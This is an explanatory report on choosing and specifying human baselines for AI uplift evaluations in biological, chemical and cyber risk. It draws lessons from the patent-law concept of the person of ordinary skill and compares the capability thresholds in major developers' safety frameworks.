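# Defining the skilled human baseline in dangerous capability evaluations

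## What an uplift claim compares

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In some evaluations, the model answers hard exam-style questions on a subject such as virology. In others, it works through a long technical task with software tools, specialists probe it in conversation, or researchers recruit people and measure how well they do a job with the model's help. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they usually substitute a safe task that resembles part of the dangerous one. They then need to argue that success at the safe task predicts success at the dangerous one, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out.

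The results of these evaluations matter to both regulators and developers. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the rules. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. Developers' own policies also commit them to strengthening their safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, known as a capability threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities anyway. Two months later, it released one underlying model in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has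 strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

A raw score gives little guidance for such decisions without a human score to compare it with. The system card for Mythos 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies a release) reports a score of 0.58 out of 1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Experts who took the test averaged 0.221, so the model scored more than two and a half times as high as they did.

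Even that comparison does not settle the question of harm. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) wants readers of any evaluation to ask what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Most people find it easier to pick the capital of Laos from four cities than to recall it, and a multiple-choice score is evidence only of the ability to pick the right answer. Similarly, spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that a model can fix a failed experiment.

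Safety depends on what a particular person can do with the model that they could not do before. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Carter Musheno, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes each harmful outcome as a gate at some height. A person's training, money, materials and staff form part of a ladder to the gate, and AI adds rungs. The same added rungs may be enough for a trained expert to reach the gate but leave a beginner far below it. Evaluators call the added rungs uplift, meaning the change in what a person can achieve on a task when given access to an AI model, compared with stated conditions without it.

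### Three claims that sound alike

People who discuss evaluations often fail to distinguish three claims: that the model by itself matches experts, that it helps novices (people with little or no experience of the field), and that it helps experts. To illustrate the difference, suppose evaluators set a difficult planning task and record how often each kind of participant succeeds.

| Who attempts the task | Success rate |
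|---|---|
| Novice with the internet | 10% |
| Novice with the internet and the model | 30% |
| Expert with the internet | 40% |
| Expert with the internet and the model | 55% |
| Model alone | 50% |

The model alone beats the unassisted expert, 50% to 40%, but that comparison doesn't measure uplift because nobody in it receives help. The claim about novices compares their 30% with the model to their 10% without it, and the claim about experts compares 55% to 40% in the same way. All three claims hold here, but one could easily hold without the others. A model might score 50% alone while novices who use it still score 10%, because they don't know what to ask or can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model well below expert level might still save an expert a lot of reading.

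Real studies show that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices with and without AI models, compared them on some tasks with experts who had only the internet, and also ran the models by themselves. The models alone often outscored the novices who were using them. The invented numbers show the same pattern. A novice who submitted the model's answer unchanged would succeed 50% of the time, but the novice's involvement lowers that to 30%.

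*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, reports a different split. The model passed the framework's bar for expert-level instruction in every domain, with raters judging between 19% and 69% of conversations to be at that level. But the measured uplift varied a lot between domains, and in chemistry the evaluators detected no gain in the scientific quality of participants' work.

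Uplift claims about experts are the least tested. In its April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rightly asked separately whether a model can match expert performance on a biological design task and whether it can improve the protocols that PhD-level biologists write. To answer the second question, it ran a trial in which some of the biologists had only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates expert uplift trials as the most risk-relevant kind of evidence in biology, but reports that Anthropic is the only developer running them, that they have no standard design, and that outsiders cannot repeat them.

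Some evaluations also use the word "uplift" without a comparison group. When Anthropic's outside specialists test a model, they rate its "uplift" from 0 to 4, where 1 corresponds to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience and 4 to a world-leading expert. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 on a par with a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. These ratings are useful as informed guesses at what the model adds, but nobody in the exercise did the task without the model, and the chemists' disagreement suggests that the guesses can be rough.

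### Controls and baselines

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and found that the comparison groups varied widely. Some had basic internet search, some had other software, and some had access to human experts. They define three terms. A control condition is the comparison group within a study, which lets researchers say the model caused the difference. A baseline is a reference point for judging how large an effect is, across studies or over time. A human baseline is a baseline anchored to what people can currently do or how they currently work.

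In the invented example, the novices with the internet are the control condition and the experts with the internet are the human baseline. If the evaluators assigned novices to the two groups at random, the control supports the claim that the model raised their success rate by 20 points. The expert baseline helps the evaluators judge how good a 30% success rate is, by showing that assisted novices scored 10 points below the experts. But an evaluator who had only that comparison could not tell how much the model contributed, since the novices might have reached 30% without it.

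"Control" means whatever the comparison group had, and assuming that it means "no AI" causes a lot of confusion. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of studies of AI coding assistants, in which programmers in the control group already have autocomplete and other software that finishes their lines for them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, gave novices more help than an existing one, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, but it answers a narrower question than a trial that compares a model with the internet. If novices with an older model already succeeded 28% of the time in the invented example, the new model's uplift would be two points instead of 20, but that would not be evidence that either model was harmless.

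Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The people-alone group should have the search engines and documents they would normally use, because removing these would exaggerate the model's benefit. The model-alone condition helps show whether assisted participants are contributing anything or just passing on the model's output. These three conditions fill the two novice rows and the last row of the table. The expert rows are extra and cost more to fill, but without at least one of them, nobody can tell how close the novices have come to a professional standard.

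### Differences, ratios and odds

The simplest measure of uplift is the difference in success rates:

difference = assisted rate − unassisted rate

For the novices this is 30 − 10, or 20 percentage points. For the experts it is 15.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio:

ratio = assisted rate ÷ unassisted rate

The ratio is 3 for the novices and about 1.4 for the experts. Because a ratio has no units, a reader can compare a result in accuracy with one in tasks per hour. Ratios are also easy to grasp, but they can hide how low a success rate remains. A rise from 1% to 3% also gives a ratio of 3, even though 97 out of every 100 attempts still fail.

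The largest possible improvement ratio also depends on how often people succeed unaided. An expert who succeeds 40% of the time can improve at most 2.5-fold, to 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. No group that starts above 20% can improve that much, so a fivefold threshold would miss a model that raised experts from 40% to 100%.

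At the other end, when nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a warning that the model has made possible something that was impossible before. That is right if the true unassisted success rate is zero, but in a small study the true rate may be higher. Ten failures out of ten are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

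The choice of measure can affect which group looks more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly equipped groups may show little relative uplift because they start from a high level, but that a modest gain could matter more in their hands, combined with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user and level of expertise. Reporting both the difference and the ratio, with the two rates they come from, takes one extra line.

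A fourth number, the odds ratio, is often mistaken for a ratio of success rates. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people using only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures. The invented novices went from a 10% success rate, or odds of 1 to 9, to a 30% success rate, or odds of 3 to 7, so they became three times as likely to succeed while their odds became 3.9 times as high. The gap widens as success becomes more common. Going from 40% to 80% doubles the success rate but multiplies the odds by six. People with 4.7 times the odds are therefore less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed, and how much less depends on the success rates, which aren't in the headline figure.

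### The share of the gap closed

Because so much concern about AI is that beginners might come to perform like experts, it is natural to ask how much of the distance between them the model covers:

share of gap closed = (assisted novice − novice) ÷ (expert − novice)

If the expert has only the internet, the model closes (30 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10), or 67%, of the gap between novice and expert. If the expert also uses the model, the share falls to (30 − 10) ÷ (55 − 10), or 44%, even though the novice's performance is the same in both cases.

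Another version of the claim is based on how much the gap itself shrank once both sides had the model. The gap fell from 30 points to 25, so by this measure the model closed 17% of it. A report could defensibly say that the model closes the gap by 67%, 44% or 17%, using the same five numbers.

The spread can be larger than that in real data. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a harmless business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Without it, the more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). When both groups had the assistant, the lead was 0.139, so the paper reports that AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. But the less educated group's own gain was 1.242 standard deviations. That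 is 227% of the original gap, which put them well ahead of educated people working without AI. The educated group also gained 0.834 from AI, and if their score with AI is the baseline, the less educated group's gain covered 90% of the distance to it. Education is a loose substitute for expertise and the task took only about twenty minutes, so these percentages are not evidence about weapons, though the same arithmetic would apply in any field.

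The right version depends on the question. Comparing the assisted novice with an expert who has no AI tests whether a model has enlarged the pool of people who can do what once took an expert. If the question is where the novice stands among people working today, the expert should have the tools that experts use. The measure also becomes unstable when the expert and the unassisted novice have similar scores. If the expert in the example had scored 12%, the share would be 1,000%, which would mostly indicate that the task did not separate experts from beginners.

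### Four choices behind the expert's 40%

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI systems that use software tools, lists precisely specified human baselines among its design principles. In the invented example, the specification would have to cover four things that the word "expert" leaves unspecified.

The evaluator first has to choose whose performance sets the skilled baseline. An ordinary practitioner, with the training and experience typical of the field, might succeed 25% of the time, and a leading specialist 70%. The assisted novice has closed 133% of the gap to the practitioner but only 33% of the gap to the specialist.

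A doctorate or ten years in a job is a reason to expect someone to do well, but it may be a poor guide to how they will do on a particular task. Zhang and colleagues classed their participants as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Such reports are easy to collect and probably adequate for identifying beginners, but they would be weaker evidence that someone belongs at the 40% mark.

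The tools and time allowed can shift the figure as much as the choice of person. The experts in that study had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and their colleagues. If they had been given a week and allowed to consult colleagues, they would presumably have scored higher, and the novices with AI would have looked less impressive by comparison.

Finally, the baseline needs a date. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. An expert from that year belongs in the 40% row of the table, while one who now works with an AI model every day is closer to the 55% row.

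## How patent law defines a person of ordinary skill

Patent judges have faced much the same choices since at least 1851. A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making or using an invention for a limited time. For a patent to be valid, the invention must not have been obvious, and the patent must explain it well enough for others to reproduce it. In US law, both requirements are measured against a hypothetical practitioner, the "person having ordinary skill in the art", or the skilled person for short. "Art" here means a technical field.

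### From the ordinary mechanic to section 103

In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the US Supreme Court struck down a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because changing the material took no more skill than an ordinary mechanic in the trade had. Congress wrote a version of this test into section 103 of the Patent Act in 1952. The current section, headed *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*, bars a patent if the differences between the invention and the prior art (roughly, what was already public) are such that the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill before the application's effective filing date.

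The Supreme Court set out how to apply the section in *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966). A court establishes what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill is ordinary in the field. It then decides whether the difference would have been obvious to someone at that level. Judges may also consider circumstances such as the invention's commercial success or other people's failed attempts to solve the same problem.

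The level of skill can decide the case, because more things are obvious to a more skilled person. The US Patent and Trademark Office notes in a footnote to its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a higher level of skill strengthens the argument that an invention was obvious.

People using the same definition could still reach different results. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court conceded that people would often disagree about what is obvious, and complained of a "notorious difference" between the standards applied by the Patent Office and the courts. To remedy this, it called for everyone to follow the same steps strictly and let the details develop case by case.

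### Evidence for a level of skill

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that specialises in US patent cases, has given trial judges a list of things to look at. As the Federal Circuit explained in *Environmental Designs, Ltd. v. Union Oil Company of California* (1983), they can consider:

- the inventor's education
- the problems that people in the field encounter
- earlier solutions to those problems
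- how quickly innovations arrive
- how sophisticated the technology is
- the education of people who work in the field

Any of these factors may outweigh the others in a particular case. The court also said that the skilled person is not a judge, a layman, someone from a remote field, or a genius in the relevant field.

Twelve years later, the list associated with the Federal Circuit's *In Re Gpac Inc* (1995) had five factors and left out the inventor's education. The omission seems right, since a person who invents something worth patenting may well have more than ordinary skill. Neither list includes weights for its factors, and Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art*, found that the court had offered remarkably little guidance on how to apply them.

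In practice, the definition often specifies education and work experience. In the Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a case about car pedals, the skilled person had an undergraduate degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, and knew vehicle pedal controls. In the Federal Circuit's *Kyocera Senco Industrial Tools Inc. v. International Trade Commission* (2022), a case about nail guns, a person could qualify with a master's degree and two years of experience designing powered nailers, a bachelor's degree and five years, or no degree and ten years.

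The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) describe *Ex parte Hiyamizu*, in which the Patent Office's own appeals board objected to the habit of defining the skilled person by credentials. The examiner had defined that person as a doctorate-level engineer or scientist who spent at least 40 hours a week on semiconductor research or development. The board replied that credentials can't define a hypothetical person, and that nothing in the application showed that the work needed a doctorate. Credentials are still used as a shorthand, presumably because they are easy to check.

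Courts sometimes have evidence of what skilled people thought or did at the time, which is more informative than knowing where they studied. *Environmental Designs* concerned a process for removing the last 3% of sulphur from a waste gas. Before they learned of the process, the chemistry experts on both sides had said that its basic approach would not solve the problem, and the Federal Circuit treated their disbelief as strong evidence that the invention was not obvious. Such evidence can also suggest that an invention was obvious. If several people arrive at an invention at nearly the same time, the USPTO guidelines treat that as strong evidence of the level of ordinary skill in the field. Evaluators can get this kind of evidence more easily than judges, because they can set a task and watch people attempt it.

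### Ordinary creativity, complete knowledge and a fixed date

Teleflex held the rights to a patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. An earlier patent, Asano, described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and other patents showed how to attach sensors. The Federal Circuit had still sided with Teleflex, reasoning in part that a designer would have had no reason to start from Asano's pedal because it was meant to solve a different problem.

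The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It said that a skilled person can often combine the teachings of several patents, and has good reason to try the known options when a problem has only a few predictable solutions. The Court called such a person "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". Working biologists and programmers also use this kind of creativity, so a baseline that tests only whether they can recall facts or follow a written procedure leaves out much of their work.

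The assumption about what the skilled person has read is less realistic. In the Federal Circuit's 1988 case *In Re Ole K. Nilssen*, the applicant called the Patent Office's version of the skilled person "manifestly absurd", because nobody is familiar with every earlier publication in a field. The court rejected the objection. Under its precedents, the skilled person knows all the prior art in the inventor's field and solutions to the same problem from outside it.

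Nilssen was surely right about real people, but the presumption has a legal purpose. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not authorise patents that take existing knowledge away from the public. If the skilled person knew only what a typical engineer had read, someone could patent an obvious variation on a forgotten article.

British courts divide the skilled person's knowledge into two parts. The skilled person is assumed to have the field's common general knowledge already. When a challenger puts forward any other relevant document, judges assume that the skilled person reads it carefully, but not that they already knew everything in it. The first part is much closer to what a real professional knows.

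Patent law assesses the skilled person's knowledge as of a specific date, which is the effective filing date for newer US applications and the time of the invention for older ones. Fixing the date helps keep courts from judging an old invention by what everyone learned from it later. A patent's date never changes, but the level of skill in a field rises from one patent to the next. The Supreme Court wrote in *KSR* that advances that enter shared knowledge "define a new threshold" for innovation. Baker Botts' *Patent Obviousness in the AI Era* describes the dispute over whether AI tools have already raised that threshold.

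### The family doctor and the ear specialist

In *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007), the Federal Circuit changed the definition of the skilled person, and this reversed the result. Less than a month after the opinion was published, Roche Molecular Systems sent it to the judge in its dispute with Stanford University with a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2007), because the definition of the skilled person mattered in that case too.

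Daiichi owned a patent on treating ear infections by putting the antibiotic ofloxacin directly into the ear. Apotex wanted to sell a generic version and argued that the invention had been obvious. The patent's effective filing date was 8 April 1988, so the question was whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person by then.

The trial judge decided that this person was a paediatrician or general practitioner, since those doctors usually see ear infections first. Because neither side had argued the point in depth, the judge relied on other cases about treatments, including one on an osteoporosis drug in which the skilled person was a doctor who treated osteoporosis. But the parties in that case had agreed on the definition, so no court had tested it.

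The definition mattered because of an article that the physician Horst Ganz published in 1986. Ganz had treated middle ear infections with drops of ciprofloxacin, a close relative of ofloxacin, and had seen no side effects. The article also advised that only ear specialists should use such drugs, and only in difficult cases. Since the trial judge's skilled person was not an ear specialist, the judge set the article aside and upheld the patent. Daiichi's expert testified that the article disclosed "nothing at all" relevant because Ganz was writing for a completely different population of physicians.

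The Federal Circuit looked at the work behind the invention. One inventor was a professor of ear, nose and throat medicine, another managed clinical development at Daiichi, and the third researched antibiotics there. They set out to make an antibiotic preparation that would cure infections without damaging the ear, and most of the patent's description covers safety tests on guinea pigs. Family doctors don't run such tests and lacked the training to develop the drops, though they could prescribe them. The court therefore replaced the family doctor with a person who develops ear medicines, or an ear specialist with training in drug formulation.

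For that person, the Ganz article was highly relevant. Apotex's expert had testified that it would lead a skilled reader to expect ofloxacin to be about as effective as ciprofloxacin and very probably safe. Daiichi had little to rebut this once the family doctor was no longer the standard, and the court held the patent invalid. The patent, the date and the article were the same as at trial, so the result changed because the definition of the skilled person had changed.

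The trial judge had defined the skilled person as someone competent to treat patients, but the patent was about developing a treatment. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by recruiting hospital physicians as the expert baseline for a laboratory planning task. Even if the physicians were highly qualified, their scores would be little evidence of how laboratory scientists perform.

### Who can speak for the skilled person

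The person of ordinary skill is hypothetical, so courts rely on expert witnesses to explain that person's point of view. In *Kyocera*, the company's witness on nail guns, John Pratt, had advanced engineering degrees and long experience designing tools that drive fasteners. But he had never designed a powered nailer, and the agreed definition required at least two years of experience doing so. The Federal Circuit held that Pratt could not testify on any issue that depended on the skilled person's point of view. It reasoned that a witness without ordinary skill in the field has no relevant expertise, so the witness's opinions are neither relevant nor reliable.

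Kyocera's opponent, Koki, proposed the definition that excluded Pratt, and Kyocera accepted it early in the case. As in *Daiichi*, a definition that drew little argument at first turned out to be decisive.

Ordinary skill is only a minimum for witnesses. The court repeated its earlier view that it would be wrong to disqualify a person of exceptional skill for being "not ordinary enough". This makes sense because a leading specialist can explain what a typical colleague would have understood. Extra expertise is similarly harmless in specialists who grade other people's answers in an evaluation. But if the participants whose own scores form the human baseline are far better than ordinary practitioners, the baseline is too high, and a minimum qualification does not prevent that.

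*Federal Circuit Versus Administrative Agencies* (Potter, 2023) argues that the *Kyocera* requirement conflicts with agency practice and earlier court decisions, and that its effects will grow as patents become more complex. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in its commentary *Kyocera Senco Indus. Tools v. Int'l Trade Comm'n*, sees particular trouble for inventions that cross disciplines, such as a computer-assisted life-science invention by a biochemist, a physician and a software engineer. Hardly any single witness would have ordinary skill in more than one of those fields.

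Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, the skilled person may be a group, such as a research or production team, when the technology requires one. British courts also use a notional team in advanced fields, with the mix of skills that a real team would have.

However, assuming a skilled team can make an invention look obvious when it was not. In *Schlumberger v. Electromagnetic Geoservices* (2010), the English Court of Appeal considered a patent on using electromagnetic surveys to tell whether a known layer of rock under the sea contained oil or water. The trial judge had assumed a team with expertise in both oil exploration and this kind of survey. The appeal judges recognised that combining the two specialities might be the inventive step, and upheld the patent. They judged obviousness by the teams that existed before the invention. When judging whether people could carry out the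 invention afterwards, they allowed the team to include anyone the patent showed was needed.

Evaluators can make the same mistake in uplift studies. Suppose a model helps a chemist mainly by providing the programming skill that a project also needs. If evaluators compare the assisted chemist with a team of chemists and programmers, the model appears to add little because the team already has that skill. The comparison would still be fair if people doing this work normally have such a team.

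### Enablement and uplift

Section 112 of the Patent Act, as quoted in the USPTO's request for comments, requires a patent's description to be full and clear enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use the invention. Lawyers call this requirement enablement. The section does not mention experiments, but courts accept that following a patent may take some trial and error, as long as the experimentation is not "undue".

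In *In re Wands* (1988), the Federal Circuit listed eight factors for deciding whether a skilled person would need undue experimentation to make and use an invention from its patent. Most of these factors have a close counterpart in an uplift study.

| *Wands* factor | Counterpart in an uplift study |
|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation needed | Time and number of attempts |
| Direction or guidance in the patent | Help that the model gives |
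| Presence of working examples | Whether that help includes worked solutions |
| Nature of the invention | The task |
| State of the prior art | What participants can find without the model |
| Relative skill of people in the field | Participants' level of skill |
| Predictability of the field | How often a sound method fails anyway |
| Breadth of the patent's claims | Range of tasks the conclusion covers |

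The inventors in *Wands* used antibodies to detect a marker of hepatitis B, and the Patent Office doubted that others could produce suitable antibodies without undue experimentation. Of their 143 promising cell lines, the inventors had fully tested nine, and four of those made the right kind of antibody. The Office counted this as four successes out of 143, or 2.8%. The court objected that the untested, frozen lines could not count as failures, which leaves four successes out of nine, or 44%. Practitioners in this field also expected to screen many candidates, so the court found the experimentation reasonable and the patent enabled. Anyone who reports a success rate for assisted novices must likewise decide whether to count unfinished or ungraded attempts as failures.

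Like an uplift study, the enablement requirement concerns what a person of given skill can do with given information, but it covers only the assisted condition. A document copied from a textbook could enable a skilled reader while adding nothing to what the reader could already do. The obviousness rule supplies something like the missing control condition. The USPTO guidelines direct examiners to consider what the skilled person knew at the relevant time and could reasonably have expected to do with that knowledge. Together, the two rules come close to requiring that a patent provide uplift, because the invention must not have been obvious to the skilled person beforehand, and the same person must be able to reproduce it with the patent in hand.

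Using the same level of skill for both rules also discourages exaggeration. A patent owner who describes the skilled person as poorly trained makes the invention look less obvious, but must then explain how that person could follow the patent's instructions. In an evaluation, a developer that recruits unusually strong experts as its human baseline makes assisted novices look less worrying, without making any other part of the study harder to justify.

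### What an evaluator can borrow

The comparison between the skilled person and a human baseline is original to this report. It does not appear in the patent opinions or evaluation papers described so far, so its only support is the reasons given for each part.

Negligence law also offers a standard of skill. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court likened the difficulty of judging obviousness to that of judging negligence. Under the well-known English test from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors with the same skill would accept the treatment as proper. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that those doctors' opinion must have a logical basis. The *Bolam* test is attractive because it relies on real professionals, but it sets a minimum for acceptable conduct, and two quite different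 treatments can both pass. An evaluator would learn little from it about how often ordinary practitioners succeed at a task.

Patent law's most useful lesson is that skill is relative to a purpose. *Daiichi* shows why an evaluator should describe the work before choosing the people, and should be able to explain why those people would normally do it. The skill levels that patent courts set don't transfer to evaluations, because courts choose a skilled person in order to deny patents to inventions that would have appeared anyway. The five years they may expect of a nail gun designer have no bearing on how much experience a virology baseline needs.

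Evaluators can also adopt patent law's practice of listing the evidence for a level of skill. Readers can better judge how far to trust the label "expert" if they know whether a study's participants qualified through their degrees, their current jobs or their scores on a similar task. The legal lists are a reasonable starting point, but they rely heavily on education, and evaluators can do better by testing people directly.

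An evaluation also needs a fixed date, because what experts can do changes over time, but the date is harder to enforce on real people. In a patent case, a witness can describe what specialists knew in 1988, and a judge can reason from that description. An evaluator can take today's tools away from participants but can't make them forget what they have learned since the chosen date.

The skilled person's complete knowledge of the literature does not carry over to capability evaluations, because no human whom an evaluator could recruit has it. A real American specialist in 1988 could easily have missed the Ganz article, which appeared in *HNO*, a German ear, nose and throat journal. Missing it makes no difference in law, but it could account for all of the uplift that a study measures, since finding and translating an obscure article is just the kind of help that an AI model gives.

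Using an imaginary expert who had read everything would also distort the measure of how much of the gap a model closes. In the invented example above, the model raised novices from 10% to 30% and closed 67% of the gap to a real expert at 40%. If complete knowledge raised the expert to 60%, the same novices would have closed only 40% of the gap, and the model would look safer only because the expert was imaginary. Following the British division of knowledge, evaluators could more realistically recruit people who have their field's common general knowledge and let them search for the rest.

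## Choosing the person the comparison needs

Skill is relative to a purpose, so an evaluator should start with the decision that the evaluation will inform. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model to the public without biology safeguards. Anyone could then use it, and most people have no laboratory training, so the developer mainly needs to know how much the model helps beginners. If the developer is instead deciding whether to give vetted biomedical laboratories a less restricted version, the evaluation should focus on trained scientists, because beginners would not get access.

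An evaluator can work back from the decision to the people in four steps:

1. Identify who could misuse the model if the developer went ahead.
2. Work out what stops those people from causing the harm today.
3. Recruit participants who resemble them, and have some work without the model as the control condition.
4. Take the human baseline from people who already have whatever the participants lack.

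A beginner may lack the practical knowledge of an ordinary laboratory scientist. The study would then compare beginners who have the internet with beginners who also have the model, and use laboratory scientists as the human baseline. A well-funded team might already employ several such scientists and lack only a rare specialist. Ordinary scientists would be a useless baseline for that team because it already has their skills. A similar team that includes the specialist would be a better baseline.

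Advice cannot remove every obstacle. OpenAI points out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon would need fissile material and specialised equipment. A study of how well people plan on paper would reveal little about whether they could obtain these, whoever took part.

The steps involve two people, the one who would use the model and the one whose skill the model would supply. Evaluators use the word "expert" for both.

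### The people in developers' thresholds

Three large developers publish their capability thresholds. The documents compared here are version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July; and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. All three developers define some of these thresholds relative to the tools of a past year or to a world without generative AI.

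| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Help them create known threats |
| OpenAI: Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a novel threat, or complete the work without human intervention |
| OpenAI: High, AI self-improvement | Every OpenAI researcher | Match a "highly performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant |
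| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make and use weapons |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist |
| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Add to expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's definition of a novice includes a "basic relevant technical background". A history graduate who has never studied biology would be a novice in the everyday sense but would lack that background. A trial that recruited only such people could therefore underestimate how much the model helps the people OpenAI is worried about. Anthropic gives undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background. A degree is easier to check, but this puts a civil engineer and a microbiologist in the same group. An evaluator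 testing against either threshold should report results separately for people who have studied biology or chemistry and people who haven't.

Google describes the actors by their resources but not their training. A virologist and a hobbyist who each have little money are both "low resourced", though a model might help them in quite different ways. Google's glossary doesn't define that term, so two evaluators could recruit very different people and both claim to be testing the threshold. Google's lower warning level for the same risks involves the same actors and differs only in the severity of the harm.

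OpenAI doesn't define the expert in its Critical threshold either. A recent PhD and a leader in the field might both count, and a model could easily be a great help to the first without helping the second. Anthropic is more precise about its novel-weapons threshold. Its example of the well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The specialist whom the model would replace is one of a "small number" of people, and a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example.

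A direct test would be hard to run. An evaluator would need teams of recent PhDs working on a safe substitute project, some with the model, some with one of those few hundred specialists and some with neither. Few specialists would have months to spare, and each could join only one or two teams. Anthropic will therefore probably rely for some time on indirect evidence, such as the outside specialists' ratings of Mythos 5.1.

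In the second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model connected to laboratory equipment would do the whole job without a user, so tests of the model alone are good evidence for that half. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out unaided, using harmless organisms. In another, called Bio-Probe, OpenAI took 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, hid the outcomes, and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. OpenAI uses Bio-Probe to explore whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test. But Bio-Probe doesn't compare researchers' choices with and without the model, so good predictions would only suggest that an expert could benefit.

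The most serious cyber threshold also doesn't depend on the user's skill. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal". Almost anyone can state a goal, so an evaluator learns little by comparing novices with experts at that level. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity. The user still matters below that level. OpenAI describes the middle cyber tier in its *Frontier Governance Framework* as substantial uplift to "small organizations".

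For AI research, all three companies measure the model against their own staff. OpenAI compares it with a research engineer, and has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High on this threshold. Google's threshold for automated research requires a model that can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" who improve AI, at a similar cost. "Any" could mean at least one team or every team, and matching every team would be much harder. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for its models to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Companies can easily find participants for these comparisons because they observe their own employees every day. But outsiders can't check the results, and people who work at these companies are probably much more skilled than the ordinary practitioner.

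### How the person affects the safeguards

The choice of person also affects how strongly a company protects a model from theft. Google recommends "security level 2+" on the RAND scale for its CBRN threshold, partly because the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of a serious attempt to steal it. Anthropic says the industry would probably need something close to level 4 for its novel-weapons threshold, because a well-resourced team might be able to steal a model or reliably get around its safeguards. If Google's evaluators found that its models mostly helped well-funded groups, the company would have to reconsider its security reasoning as well as its choice of participants.

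OpenAI's legal framework places experts in both its lowest and highest CBRN tiers, with novices between them, because each tier combines a person with an outcome. The lowest tier includes models that give experts "minor uplift", the middle tier covers help for novices with known threats, and the highest tier includes help for experts with novel threats. A large gain for an expert working on a known threat has no obvious place. The lowest tier also covers models that lower barriers for experts, but such a gain seems too serious to belong there.

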